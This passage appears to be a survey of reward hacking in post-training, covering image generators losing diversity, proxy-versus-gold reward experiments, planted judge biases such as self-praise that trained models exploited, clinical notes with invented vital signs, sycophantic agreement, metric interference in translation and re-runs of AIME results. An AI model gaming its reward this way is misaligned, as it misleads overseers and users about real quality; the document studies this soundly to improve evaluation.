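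| Method, at a GenEval score of about 0.95 | Speed relative to Flow-GRPO | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (GenEval 0.63) | – | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 114 | 0.155 |
| AWM | 8 | 159 | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | 24 | 144 | 0.109 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 52 | 133 | 0.163 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 44 | 113 | 0.184 |

DiffusionNFT's main claimed advantage is speed, but by this measure it drifted further than Flow-GRPO to reach about the same reward. A faster method doesn't have to drift that far, since RAM with the higher β was faster still and drifted no more than Flow-GRPO. The DiffusionNFT and AWM rows each come from one training run. Drift at β = 1 had a standard deviation of 16 across three runs of RAM, so a gap of 30 between two models trained once each is at most suggestive.

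### What a held-out reward can miss

A preference score that no model trained on can rise while diversity falls, so adding one to a reward-only table may not reveal the loss of diversity. Passaro and colleagues tracked one such score, ImageReward, alongside diversity during RAM training on GenEval with β = 1. In the first 30 steps, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later reached 1.19 to 1.23, and diversity stayed between 0.155 and 0.168 from step 60 on. ImageReward also rose and diversity fell on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts.

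ImageReward scores each picture separately, so 64 near-copies of a good picture get the same average as 64 different pictures of equal quality. For this reason, Passaro and colleagues report held-out rewards but do not use them to measure reward hacking.

ImageReward's scores may still be accurate for each individual picture. Training on GenEval teaches a model to include the requested objects, and people may well prefer the results. Whether the lost variety counts as reward hacking depends on what the model is meant to do. Someone who wants one picture of a zebra beside a fire hydrant may lose nothing, but a designer who wants twenty ideas loses a great deal. If a paper doesn't specify the intended user, readers can't tell whether the lost variety is reward hacking.

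Training on more rewards did not help either. The DiffusionNFT model trained on five rewards had the best PickScore, HPSv2.1, aesthetic, ImageReward and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that rates images) results in Zheng and colleagues' table. When Passaro and colleagues tested the released model, its diversity on the GenEval prompts was 0.102, about a third of the starting model's. Zheng and colleagues also call ImageReward out-of-domain for this model, while Passaro and colleagues strike it out as too close to the preference scores used in training. Passaro and colleagues' classification is better, given how much those scorers have in common.

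Passaro and colleagues apply the same strictness to their own method, DFR. If a version of DFR uses an image encoder in training, they strike out results computed with that encoder or a closely related one. DFR adds to each image's reward a term that depends on the whole group of images. One version rewards an image for differing from the others in its group, and two versions also pull the group toward the starting model's output. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the three versions had higher diversity than RAM (0.193 to 0.225, against 0.174) and slightly lower drift.

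The rule still has a gap. The most diverse version trains on one half of DreamSim, and the main table tests it on the other half. Both halves were trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, so the test metric is still related to the training metric. The version that compares images without an outside encoder gives cleaner evidence, and its gain is smaller, from 0.174 to 0.196. The evaluation did not include human judgements of whether the images looked more varied.

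Chen and colleagues call this loss of variety "preference mode collapse" and trace it to biases in the reward model. HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images. In their example, the generator responds to a minimalist prompt with an oily, overworked image, which the reward model scores highly although a person rates it low. Their method, D²-Align, first learns a correction to the reward and then trains the generator on the corrected reward.

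They built DivGenBench to measure the collapse, using 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for identity, artistic style, layout and tone. The prompts name specific attributes, and each group has its own measure of how widely the images vary, for example across faces or styles. The DreamSim diversity that Passaro and colleagues measure compares images generated from the same prompt, while DivGenBench tests whether different prompts still produce different images. A model could fail one test and pass the other. DivGenBench comes from the team whose method it favours, so results from other groups would be stronger evidence.

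### A score that subtracts the hacking

Another response is to add a quality check to the reward. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, another open image generator, on the OCR and GenEval rewards. They noticed that Flow-GRPO raised its OCR score by making the lettering huge and upright, which makes the text easier for a text-recognition program to read but leaves less room for the rest of the picture. Their method, GDRO, learns from images generated in advance and ranked by reward.

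To compare the two, the paper defines a corrected score, r × (u − 3) + 0.2, where r is the reward and u is the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for prompt alignment, coherence and style, each from 1 to 5. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw. If reward hacking makes the image worse, u should fall and lower the corrected score. The last column below replaces the 3 with 1, the lowest possible rating.

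| Model, OCR task | Reward r | Average rating u | Corrected score | Same formula with u − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 3.43 | 0.449 | 1.62 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.40 | 0.548 | 2.29 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.29 | 0.481 | 2.39 |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.42 | 0.570 | 2.31 |

Which model ranks first depends on the constant 3 in the formula. With any constant below about 2, the most heavily hacked model comes first. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because u mostly falls between 3 and 4, which is convenient but has no deeper justification. Applying the formula to the published ratings also gives GDRO 0.565 rather than the published 0.570, so GDRO still leads, but by slightly less.

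For GenEval, Wang and colleagues dropped the alignment rating from u because it rose as hacking got worse. Their reason is plausible, since GenEval prompts describe little except the objects, so a picture can lose all its detail and still match its prompt. But they adjusted the check after seeing which way it moved. GDRO still leads on GenEval when the alignment rating is put back. Wang and colleagues say the score follows the trend of hacking but cannot measure its degree precisely.

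Their user study is better evidence. They showed 21 people 20 sets of four images from the OCR task, one from each model in the table, and asked them to pick a winner on each of three criteria. On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were ties, although the OCR rewards of the trained models ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. On general quality, GDRO won 34% of the votes and the untrained FLUX.1-dev won 33%. Flow-GRPO won 18% at the earlier checkpoint and 8% at the later one. People therefore saw no benefit from the last 0.08 of OCR reward but clearly saw the loss in general quality. Twenty sets is a small sample of prompts, and the 21 votes on each set all concern the same four images.

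### How much of an advantage people see

Bhatnagar measured the overstatement in one case by comparing the public Flow-GRPO model, trained with GenEval as its reward, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which had no reward training. The aim was to find how many Stable Diffusion images one Flow-GRPO image is worth. In the main test, Stable Diffusion generated 16 images per prompt and a picker chose one, while Flow-GRPO generated a single image.

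Earlier comparisons of this kind used the evaluation metric to pick the best image, which nobody can do in practice and which rewards the metric's errors. Bhatnagar picked images with a vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question, whether the image showed the prompt, and judged them with two other models. An image counted as correct only if it passed both judges. One judge was a vision-language model from a different family, which answered separate questions about each part of the prompt. The other applied GenEval's rules with a different object detector, so it was the same kind of scorer as the training reward.

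The 398 test prompts were new to the trained model. 258 of them used harder combinations of objects that GenEval's detector recognizes, and 140 used everyday objects that it doesn't. Before generating any test image, Bhatnagar wrote down the picker, the number of draws, the judges' thresholds and a single primary test. The plan is in a private repository with a time stamp, which is weaker than a public registry but much more than most papers offer.

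A single image from the untrained model was correct for 41.2% of prompts, the picked image for 58.8% and the trained model's image for 68.0%. The trained model's lead over the picked image was 9.3 points, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 12.8, but it depended on the judge. With the detector judge alone, the lead was 9.6 points. With the vision-language judge alone, the untrained model's picked image was ahead by 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

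Bhatnagar then had three labellers who had no part in the design judge images without knowing which model had made them. Reinforcement learning came out ahead by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.3). Because this check came after the main result, Bhatnagar planned a second one before drawing its images, and in that check reinforcement learning led by 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1).

The human labels from the first check also show where each judge went wrong.

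| First human check | Picked from 16 untrained images | One trained image | Lead of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 |
| Detector judge: correct images passed | 78.9% | 89.7% | |
| Detector judge: wrong images passed | 13.6% | 9.4% | |
| Detector judge: all images passed | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 |
| Vision-language judge: correct images passed | 95.0% | 95.0% | |
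| Vision-language judge: wrong images passed | 34.7% | 18.8% | |
| Vision-language judge: all images passed | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 |

The detector judge doubled the lead mainly by rejecting more of the untrained model's correct images. Much of this came from prompts with colours, where the judge used the same CLIP colour classifier as the training reward. The shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, since the judge was still uneven with a colour classifier trained elsewhere. The vision-language judge erased the lead by accepting more of the untrained model's incorrect images. The picker had selected each of that model's images over 15 others, so the incorrect ones tended to have errors that vision-language models fail to detect.

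Bhatnagar also scored the images with the actual GenEval reward, on prompts whose objects it can recognize. The reward showed leads of 10 to 17 points where people saw 6 to 7. The optimized reward therefore overstated the gain roughly twofold here, even on prompts absent from the model's training. That factor is uncertain because the intervals around the human results are wide. After correction for the study's many tests, only the vision-language judge's results differ significantly from people's. The factor also may not apply to a comparison of two methods trained on the same reward, since both could benefit from the same bias.

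The trained model has a real and large advantage on the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. People found it ahead by 34 to 48 points on these prompts, whichever picker chose the untrained image. A person looking through eight untrained images found a correct one for only 52% of the position prompts, while a single trained image was correct for 92%. On the other 319 prompts, the picked image did as well as the trained one or better, and a person needed to look at only about three untrained images. The overall lead therefore depends heavily on the share of position prompts in the test, which was 20% here and is 18% in GenEval.

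In a further experiment, on 33 prompts with a large gain, Bhatnagar let the trained model carry out the first 8 of 40 sampling steps and the untrained model finish. This kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept 30%. The first steps fix the rough layout of a picture, so the training seems to have taught the model to arrange objects. The drift penalty may also matter, since a Flow-GRPO run without one was less accurate on the test prompts and had no lead over the picked images.

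## Experiments that compare the optimized score with an independent one

Because people and the GenEval reward had both scored images from the same two models, Bhatnagar could estimate that the reward overstated a gain about twofold. Such pairs of scores are more common in text generation, where researchers began training models directly on automatic metrics in the mid-2010s. The second score sometimes comes from human readers but more often from another model. When it comes from a model, the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the model is independent of the reward.

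### Early results with BLEU and ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three models to summarize news articles. The first learned to predict each next word of a human-written summary. The second used reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with the human one. The third combined both objectives, because Paulus and colleagues expected word prediction to keep the text natural while the reward raised the score.

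| Training | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1, but human readers found its summaries the least readable. The abstract reports a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 for "our model" and says people judged its summaries to be of higher quality. Both statements are accurate, but the score came from the reward-only model and the favourable human result came from the combined one.

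The human evaluation was still useful. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) compares a new method with the earlier ones but leaves out the reward-only model's scores because of that model's poor readability. ROUGE alone would have given no reason to exclude the model, which was the strongest baseline.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a similar trial in translation. Google's engineers trained a model to predict human translations, then refined it using a sentence-level score similar to BLEU as the reward, until BLEU on a development set stopped rising. With the simplest method of choosing a translation, the refinement raised English-to-French BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. The engineers could also adjust the method to avoid translations that were too short or skipped part of the source. With the best adjustment for each model,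 BLEU was 31.4 without the refinement and 32.2 with it, a gain of 0.8 points rather than 1.7. Raters fluent in both languages, who scored translations from 0 to 6, saw almost no benefit from the refinement. The BLEU gain may have been too small for them to detect, so this is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the summaries are.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's chat model with ChatGPT using two judges, GPT-4 and Meta's own reward models, which had also guided the training. Meta's model had a lower win rate under GPT-4. GPT-4 has its own biases, so its figure isn't necessarily the true one, but readers could see that the size of the lead depended on the judge.

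### A gold model in place of people

Collecting human ratings throughout a training run is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model during training. Because the gold score is the target by definition in this setup, the experimenters can measure the proxy's error at any point without paying for human ratings.

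Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score. Let d be the square root of the drift, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting model:

- for best-of-N, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the drift is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a small increase in the ratio of α to β can move the peak much further out.

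If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold gain from best-of-N peaks at a drift of 4 (about 147 draws per prompt) and falls back to zero at a drift of 16 (about 24 million draws). The gain is 0.75 at drifts of both 1 and 9, although the proxy score would normally be much higher at 9. Two methods of equal quality can therefore have very different proxy scores just because one stopped earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used the same design for creative writing. Its proxies are generative reward models, language models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. The gold model is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story in each pair with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold model then labelled other pairs to train the proxies,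 which had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. A proxy then compared new stories from the story-writing model, which learned to write more like the winners.

Raychev and colleagues used each judge's verdicts to compute Elo ratings, as used in chess, for snapshots taken during training. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter writer and a proxy of the same size, the proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so the proxy and gold ratings can't be compared directly, but each change can be converted into a win rate. A lead of D points corresponds to winning 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons. The later snapshot should therefore beat the earlier one about 72% of the time according to the proxy ratings, but lose about 85% of the time according to the gold ratings.

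Raychev and colleagues caution that the result shows two models diverging, not a measured decline in quality as judged by people. The gold model was trained on votes on stories written by people, and nobody checked it against human readers on stories generated late in training. The ratings also fluctuate. Between steps 450 and 460, this writer's gold rating fell from 577 to 502, while that of a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge rose from 414 to 542, which reversed their order. The fall of 301 points is larger than those swings, but it comes from a single run.

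The same caution applies to the study's main comparison, between proxy judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and judges that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but training against the verdict-only judges produced writers with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The gold model is also a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may share errors with the verdict-only judges. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best snapshots from two of the settings, it chose the verdict-only side's story in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The gold model, like the image scorers, does not penalize repetition across prompts, and in one setting 94% of the verdict-only stories at the peak opened with the same line.

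More optimization did not always lower the gold rating. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training kept the writing model close to its starting point. The weakest constraint they tested gave the highest gold rating, 1122, compared with 357 for the strongest. A large drift from the starting point is therefore not proof of reward hacking.

### Planted biases

Comparing a proxy with a gold model measures how far their scores diverge, but doesn't identify which of the proxy's flaws the training exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead deliberately added a known flaw to the reward. They scored each answer with an ordinary model judge, called the clean judge, and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The overstatement is known exactly, because the average training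 reward exceeds the average clean score by 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature.

The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific output format. Wang and colleagues planted each one separately while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight resulting settings.

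| Reward used in training | Instructions: step when hacking began | IFBench score | Health: step when hacking began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| Clean judge only | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 301 | 27.3 | not exploited | – |
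| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | – | 68 | 43.2 |

Every model that exploited a bias did worse than the model trained on the clean judge. On the health task, two of the three that exploited a bias still scored higher than the untrained model, so a paper that compared them only with the untrained model could report an improvement and miss most of the damage.

The result also depended on the benchmark. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows verifiable instructions, the self-praising model scored 9.6 points lower than the clean one. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judge compares pairs of answers, it scored 2.0 points higher (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that some hacked styles happen to get better ratings from that judge.

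Hacking started earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when answers with the feature succeed more often than those without it. On the instruction task, hacking started first for particular words (1.09), then for the format (0.86) and last for self-praise (0.53). The health task had the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that training first reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, and the bonus then becomes the main thing reinforcing it. With only six runs, this is still a hypothesis.

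The model may have needed more training to exploit the other two biases, since the features were rare in those tasks. A method tested at step 200 of the instruction task would also have looked immune to self-praise, which took hold near step 480. The absence of hacking in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would be free of it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an automated investigator could tell when hacking starts from the prompts, rubrics, answers and visible scores, without seeing the clean scores. The best version's estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately found nothing in three of the runs. Much of the evidence seems to be in how the answers change over time, which a few samples from the final model would not show.

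### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation researchers often try to avoid this problem by optimizing one metric and reporting another. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that works. The paper defines metric interference as using the same or related metrics both to develop a system and to evaluate it. The metric, or a related one, has then already influenced which translations the system produces, so the evaluation score partly reflects that influence.

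Pombal and colleagues studied two cases. In the first, the optimization was indirect, through the selection of training data. They trained copies of a small Gemma model on 80,000 example translations from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and each of the others got the examples that one metric rated highest. The metrics were CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET, all neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. For English to Chinese, the best model by each metric was the one trained on that metric's selection. Selection also beat random sampling on almost every metric, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores could not be used to determine which selection was best.

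The paper reports similar conclusions for the other language pairs, but its results there look milder. CometKiwi's selection came first in 26 of the 27 comparisons for English to German, German to English and Chinese to English (nine metrics for each pair). MetricX and xCOMET mostly gave it higher scores than their own selections. A real difference in quality can therefore outweigh interference through training data.

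In the second case, Pombal and colleagues used a metric to select translations directly. They applied Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR), a method related to best-of-N, to Tower-v2, a strong translation model. The system generated 20 translations of each sentence, used a metric to compare each one with the others, and kept the one that agreed best with the rest. Each run used a different metric. The baseline was greedy decoding, which builds one translation by picking the most probable next word at each step.

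| English to Chinese | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |

The first two columns are metrics of character or word overlap with a reference translation, and the other three are neural metrics. MBR with COMET gained more than one COMET point. According to a published conversion, people would normally prefer a system with a gain of that size more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that the conversion fails here because the gain is inflated. Scores from language-model judges can be inflated in the same way. For Chinese-to-English translation, MBR with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average score from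 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

MBR with COMET raised the neural metrics but lowered chrF and BLEU. It probably did improve the translations, since earlier human evaluations found that MBR with neural metrics beats greedy decoding. chrF and BLEU may have fallen partly because they penalize good translations that are worded differently from the reference. Neither group of metrics gives the true size of the gain, because the neural metrics exaggerate it and chrF and BLEU may hide it.

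Scores for individual sentences explain more than the averages. When Pombal and colleagues compared a larger Tower model with a smaller one, both decoded greedily, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they compared MBR with greedy decoding, the two metrics did so on about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF dropped on roughly a third. Very large COMET gains tended to come with losses on other metrics. Selection explains this pattern, because COMET has often overrated a translation that wins by an unusually large margin.

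Optimizing one metric also causes some distortion in related metrics. Using BLEURT to choose translations made COMET scores diverge from chrF, though less than using COMET itself did. BLEURT and COMET have similar architectures and training data, and their scores had a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same sentence. An error that raises a translation's BLEURT score will often raise its COMET score too, as in the earlier arithmetic on shared errors. In the table, CometKiwi rises under MBR with either COMET or BLEURT. An author who optimized COMET and used CometKiwi as the outside check would find a reassuring improvement of 0.72.

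Human ratings came from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition. A Tower system that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all eleven language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgement. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with the human scores sentence by sentence and found the same distortion as between COMET and chrF. COMET may still rank ordinary translations well, but it loses its correlation with human judgement on these translations because MBR selected them partly due to COMET's errors.

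Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, needs no human ratings. It fits a statistical model (a random forest) on translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. It then applies the model to the affected system's translations and replaces their real COMET scores with the predicted ones. If a translation has a very high COMET score but ordinary scores on the other metrics, MintAdjust gives it the COMET score that translations with those ordinary scores usually get.

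Pombal and colleagues tested the correction with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this measure compares the confidence that one is better based on human judgments with the confidence based on the metric's scores. A value of 1 means that the two confidence levels always match.

| Score used to rank systems | All pairs that include the Tower system | Pairs with other strong systems |
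|---|---|---|
| COMET (the interfering metric) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching from COMET to any other single metric made the ranking slightly or much worse, so the usual advice to report a metric that was not optimized would not have helped here. MintAdjust came first, but its lead over plain COMET was negligible for all pairs and small for the strong systems. About three-fifths of the lead among strong systems came from one language pair, Japanese to Chinese. Other choices of input metrics and training systems raised the overall figure as high as 0.8656, but that is the best of 18 variants scored on the same competition data and needs testing on new data.

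MintAdjust is also limited because its inputs may share errors with COMET. If every neural metric overrates the same kind of sentence, MintAdjust's prediction will be too high as well. Pombal and colleagues also did not test a model trained by reinforcement learning or on preferences, as is usual in post-training. They left that for later work and noted that there is too little human evaluation data to study it properly.

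Post-training researchers may not have heard of these findings. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* counts citations for papers on reward models and evaluation metrics from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% crossed between the two fields, though the count is approximate because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts. A small experiment shows what researchers can miss as a result. One benchmark for reward models included difficult pairs of translations. Its creators concluded that the task called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, picked the better Chinese translation in 86% of pairs, against 80% for GPT-4o, but did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

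Because of Goodhart's law, the paper recommends that the fields share methods but stay separate. Pombal and colleagues' results support that advice. If everyone trains on the best available metric, the remaining metrics may be too similar to it, or too crude, to check the result.

### A judge validated on the wrong outputs

Some developers have experts label a few outputs and correct the judge before training starts. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, found that the benefit can depend on which outputs the experts see. In their task, a model wrote a clinical note from a doctor-patient conversation. The judge scored how complete the note was, and it gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the conversation never mentioned them.

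The untrained model rarely invented vital signs, so a sample of its notes would seldom expose the judge's flaw. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore compared two ways to choose eight notes for labelling. The first sampled ordinary notes from the untrained model. The second, envelope sampling, drew notes from a model already trained against the faulty judge and gave extra weight to the less likely ones. For each set, a language model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model against the revised judge.

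| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored higher than the untrained one on the original completeness measure, so a paper reporting only that measure would present both as improvements. The reference judge scored the envelope version 0.095 higher than the other trained model (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150), but only 0.007 higher than the untrained model, despite its clear rise in completeness. The judge was a GPT-5.6 model rather than a group of physicians, so these quality scores are less certain than they look. The invented vital signs are firmer evidence, since anyone can check a note against the conversation.

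Dandapanthula and colleagues used a smaller experiment to isolate the cause. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. It could choose only the correct answer or the user's, so they could calculate the effect of training exactly. Its error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% under a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 envelope labels instead, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Papers that validate a model judge only on ordinary outputs risk missing this kind of bias for the same reason.

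### Exact match as reward and metric

Training on the reported metric doesn't always give a method an unfair advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained an 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The third is token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different seeds, and tested it on seven sets of questions, six of which weren't used in training.

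| Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 | Reference answer appears in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 |
| Token F1 with format minimum | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 |

The model trained on the first reward, exact match, came last on that metric and on both others, so being evaluated on the metric it was trained on gave it no visible advantage here. The three metrics are not independent, however, because they all use the same reference answers.

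Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match gave the model too little to learn from. Their algorithm samples five attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all five get the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from the group. Early in training, about 4.5% of attempts were exactly right. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts would fail about 79% of the time (0.955⁵), and the share would be higher with a mixture of easy and hard questions. Token F1 can still give a nearly correct answer a higher reward than a completely wrong one. Jayadas and colleagues did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not test this explanation directly.

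Ranking the versions by training reward would have been misleading. In one set of runs with the same seed, the version with a format minimum reached the highest reward, 0.358, because well-formed wrong answers earned credit, but it had the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training. The exact-match version reached a reward of 0.216 with a slightly higher rate of exact matches.

The result covers only one small model over the first 180 training steps, and Jayadas and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint on the same questions they used to report results. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last in all three seeds by chance one time in 27. In longer runs, exact match came last in only two of the three seeds, and one exact-match run improved from 0.249 to 0.318, so training on exact match may just be slower. By contrast, in an earlier study of models with at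 least 3 billion parameters, training on token F1 alone did worse than training on exact match because the model stopped giving final answers. F1 did better only after the researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

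## Re-running published claims about reasoning models

In mathematics and coding, the benchmark usually applies the same check as the reward. This is less harmful than testing on a learned preference score, but a paper can still overstate its gain if it measures the starting model badly, relies on one lucky run, gives the trained model more attempts, or uses test problems that the model saw in pretraining. Other researchers can often detect these flaws by rerunning the released models.

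Re-runs have weakened published results in older fields too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that two groups of runs of the same algorithm, differing only in their random seeds, could look like two different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) found that published comparisons on video games often used too few runs to support their conclusions. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested methods that teach a model which images are similar, and found that under equal conditions the newer methods were at best marginally better than the old ones.

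### Scores on thirty questions

Papers on reasoning models often report results on AIME, a competition for American school students. The 2024 and 2025 tests, AIME'24 and AIME'25, have 30 questions each, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model can easily gain or lose a question or two between runs.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-ran recent open models on six mathematics tests. In the original evaluations, some developers had sampled one answer per question and others 64, and the maximum answer length had ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (fragments of text). The paper used the same hardware, software and answer checker for every model, but gave each model its own best sampling settings and prompt format. It ran the three smallest tests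 ten times and the others three times.

Many of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For this group, the standard deviation between runs was 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME'24, but less than 2 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of it would differ by at least 7 points about 30% of the time. Scores also depended on hardware. One model's average varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

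In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-ran some of the same models, averaging over 32 answers per question. Their results can be compared with the earlier ones.

| AIME'24 score | Reported by developers | Re-run by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Re-run by Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | – |
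| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's lead over the starting score of 28.7 shrinks from 18.0 points to between 1 and 2 in the re-runs. DeepScaleR's lead over the same score shrinks from 14.4 points to between 8 and 10, more than half of its original size. The two re-runs agree closely on both models, so neither team's settings are likely to have caused the drops.

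Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant gains among the models with this starting point. That is a little harsh, because one of their charts compares the trained models' averages with the spread of the starting model's single runs, and an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. By a rough calculation, STILL-3's 6.0-point lead on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors, which would be unusual if it came only from chance in sampling the answers. Its 1.7-point lead on AIME'25 is well within chance. The gains are much smaller than originally reported, but some are probably above zero.

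Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model with no such training in reasoning. Three methods raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained heavily on mathematics, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues name Open Reasoner Zero as the one exception, saying it beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by large margins on every benchmark. Their table shows it ahead on five of the six benchmarks but behind on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, where it scored 31.6% and its counterpart scored 34.9%.

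The gains were also less likely to appear on a newer test. Two of the three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME'24 score by 7 and 10 points but changed its AIME'25 score by less than a point. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Leaked test problems could produce the same pattern, since AIME'24, unlike AIME'25, was online before some of these models were trained.

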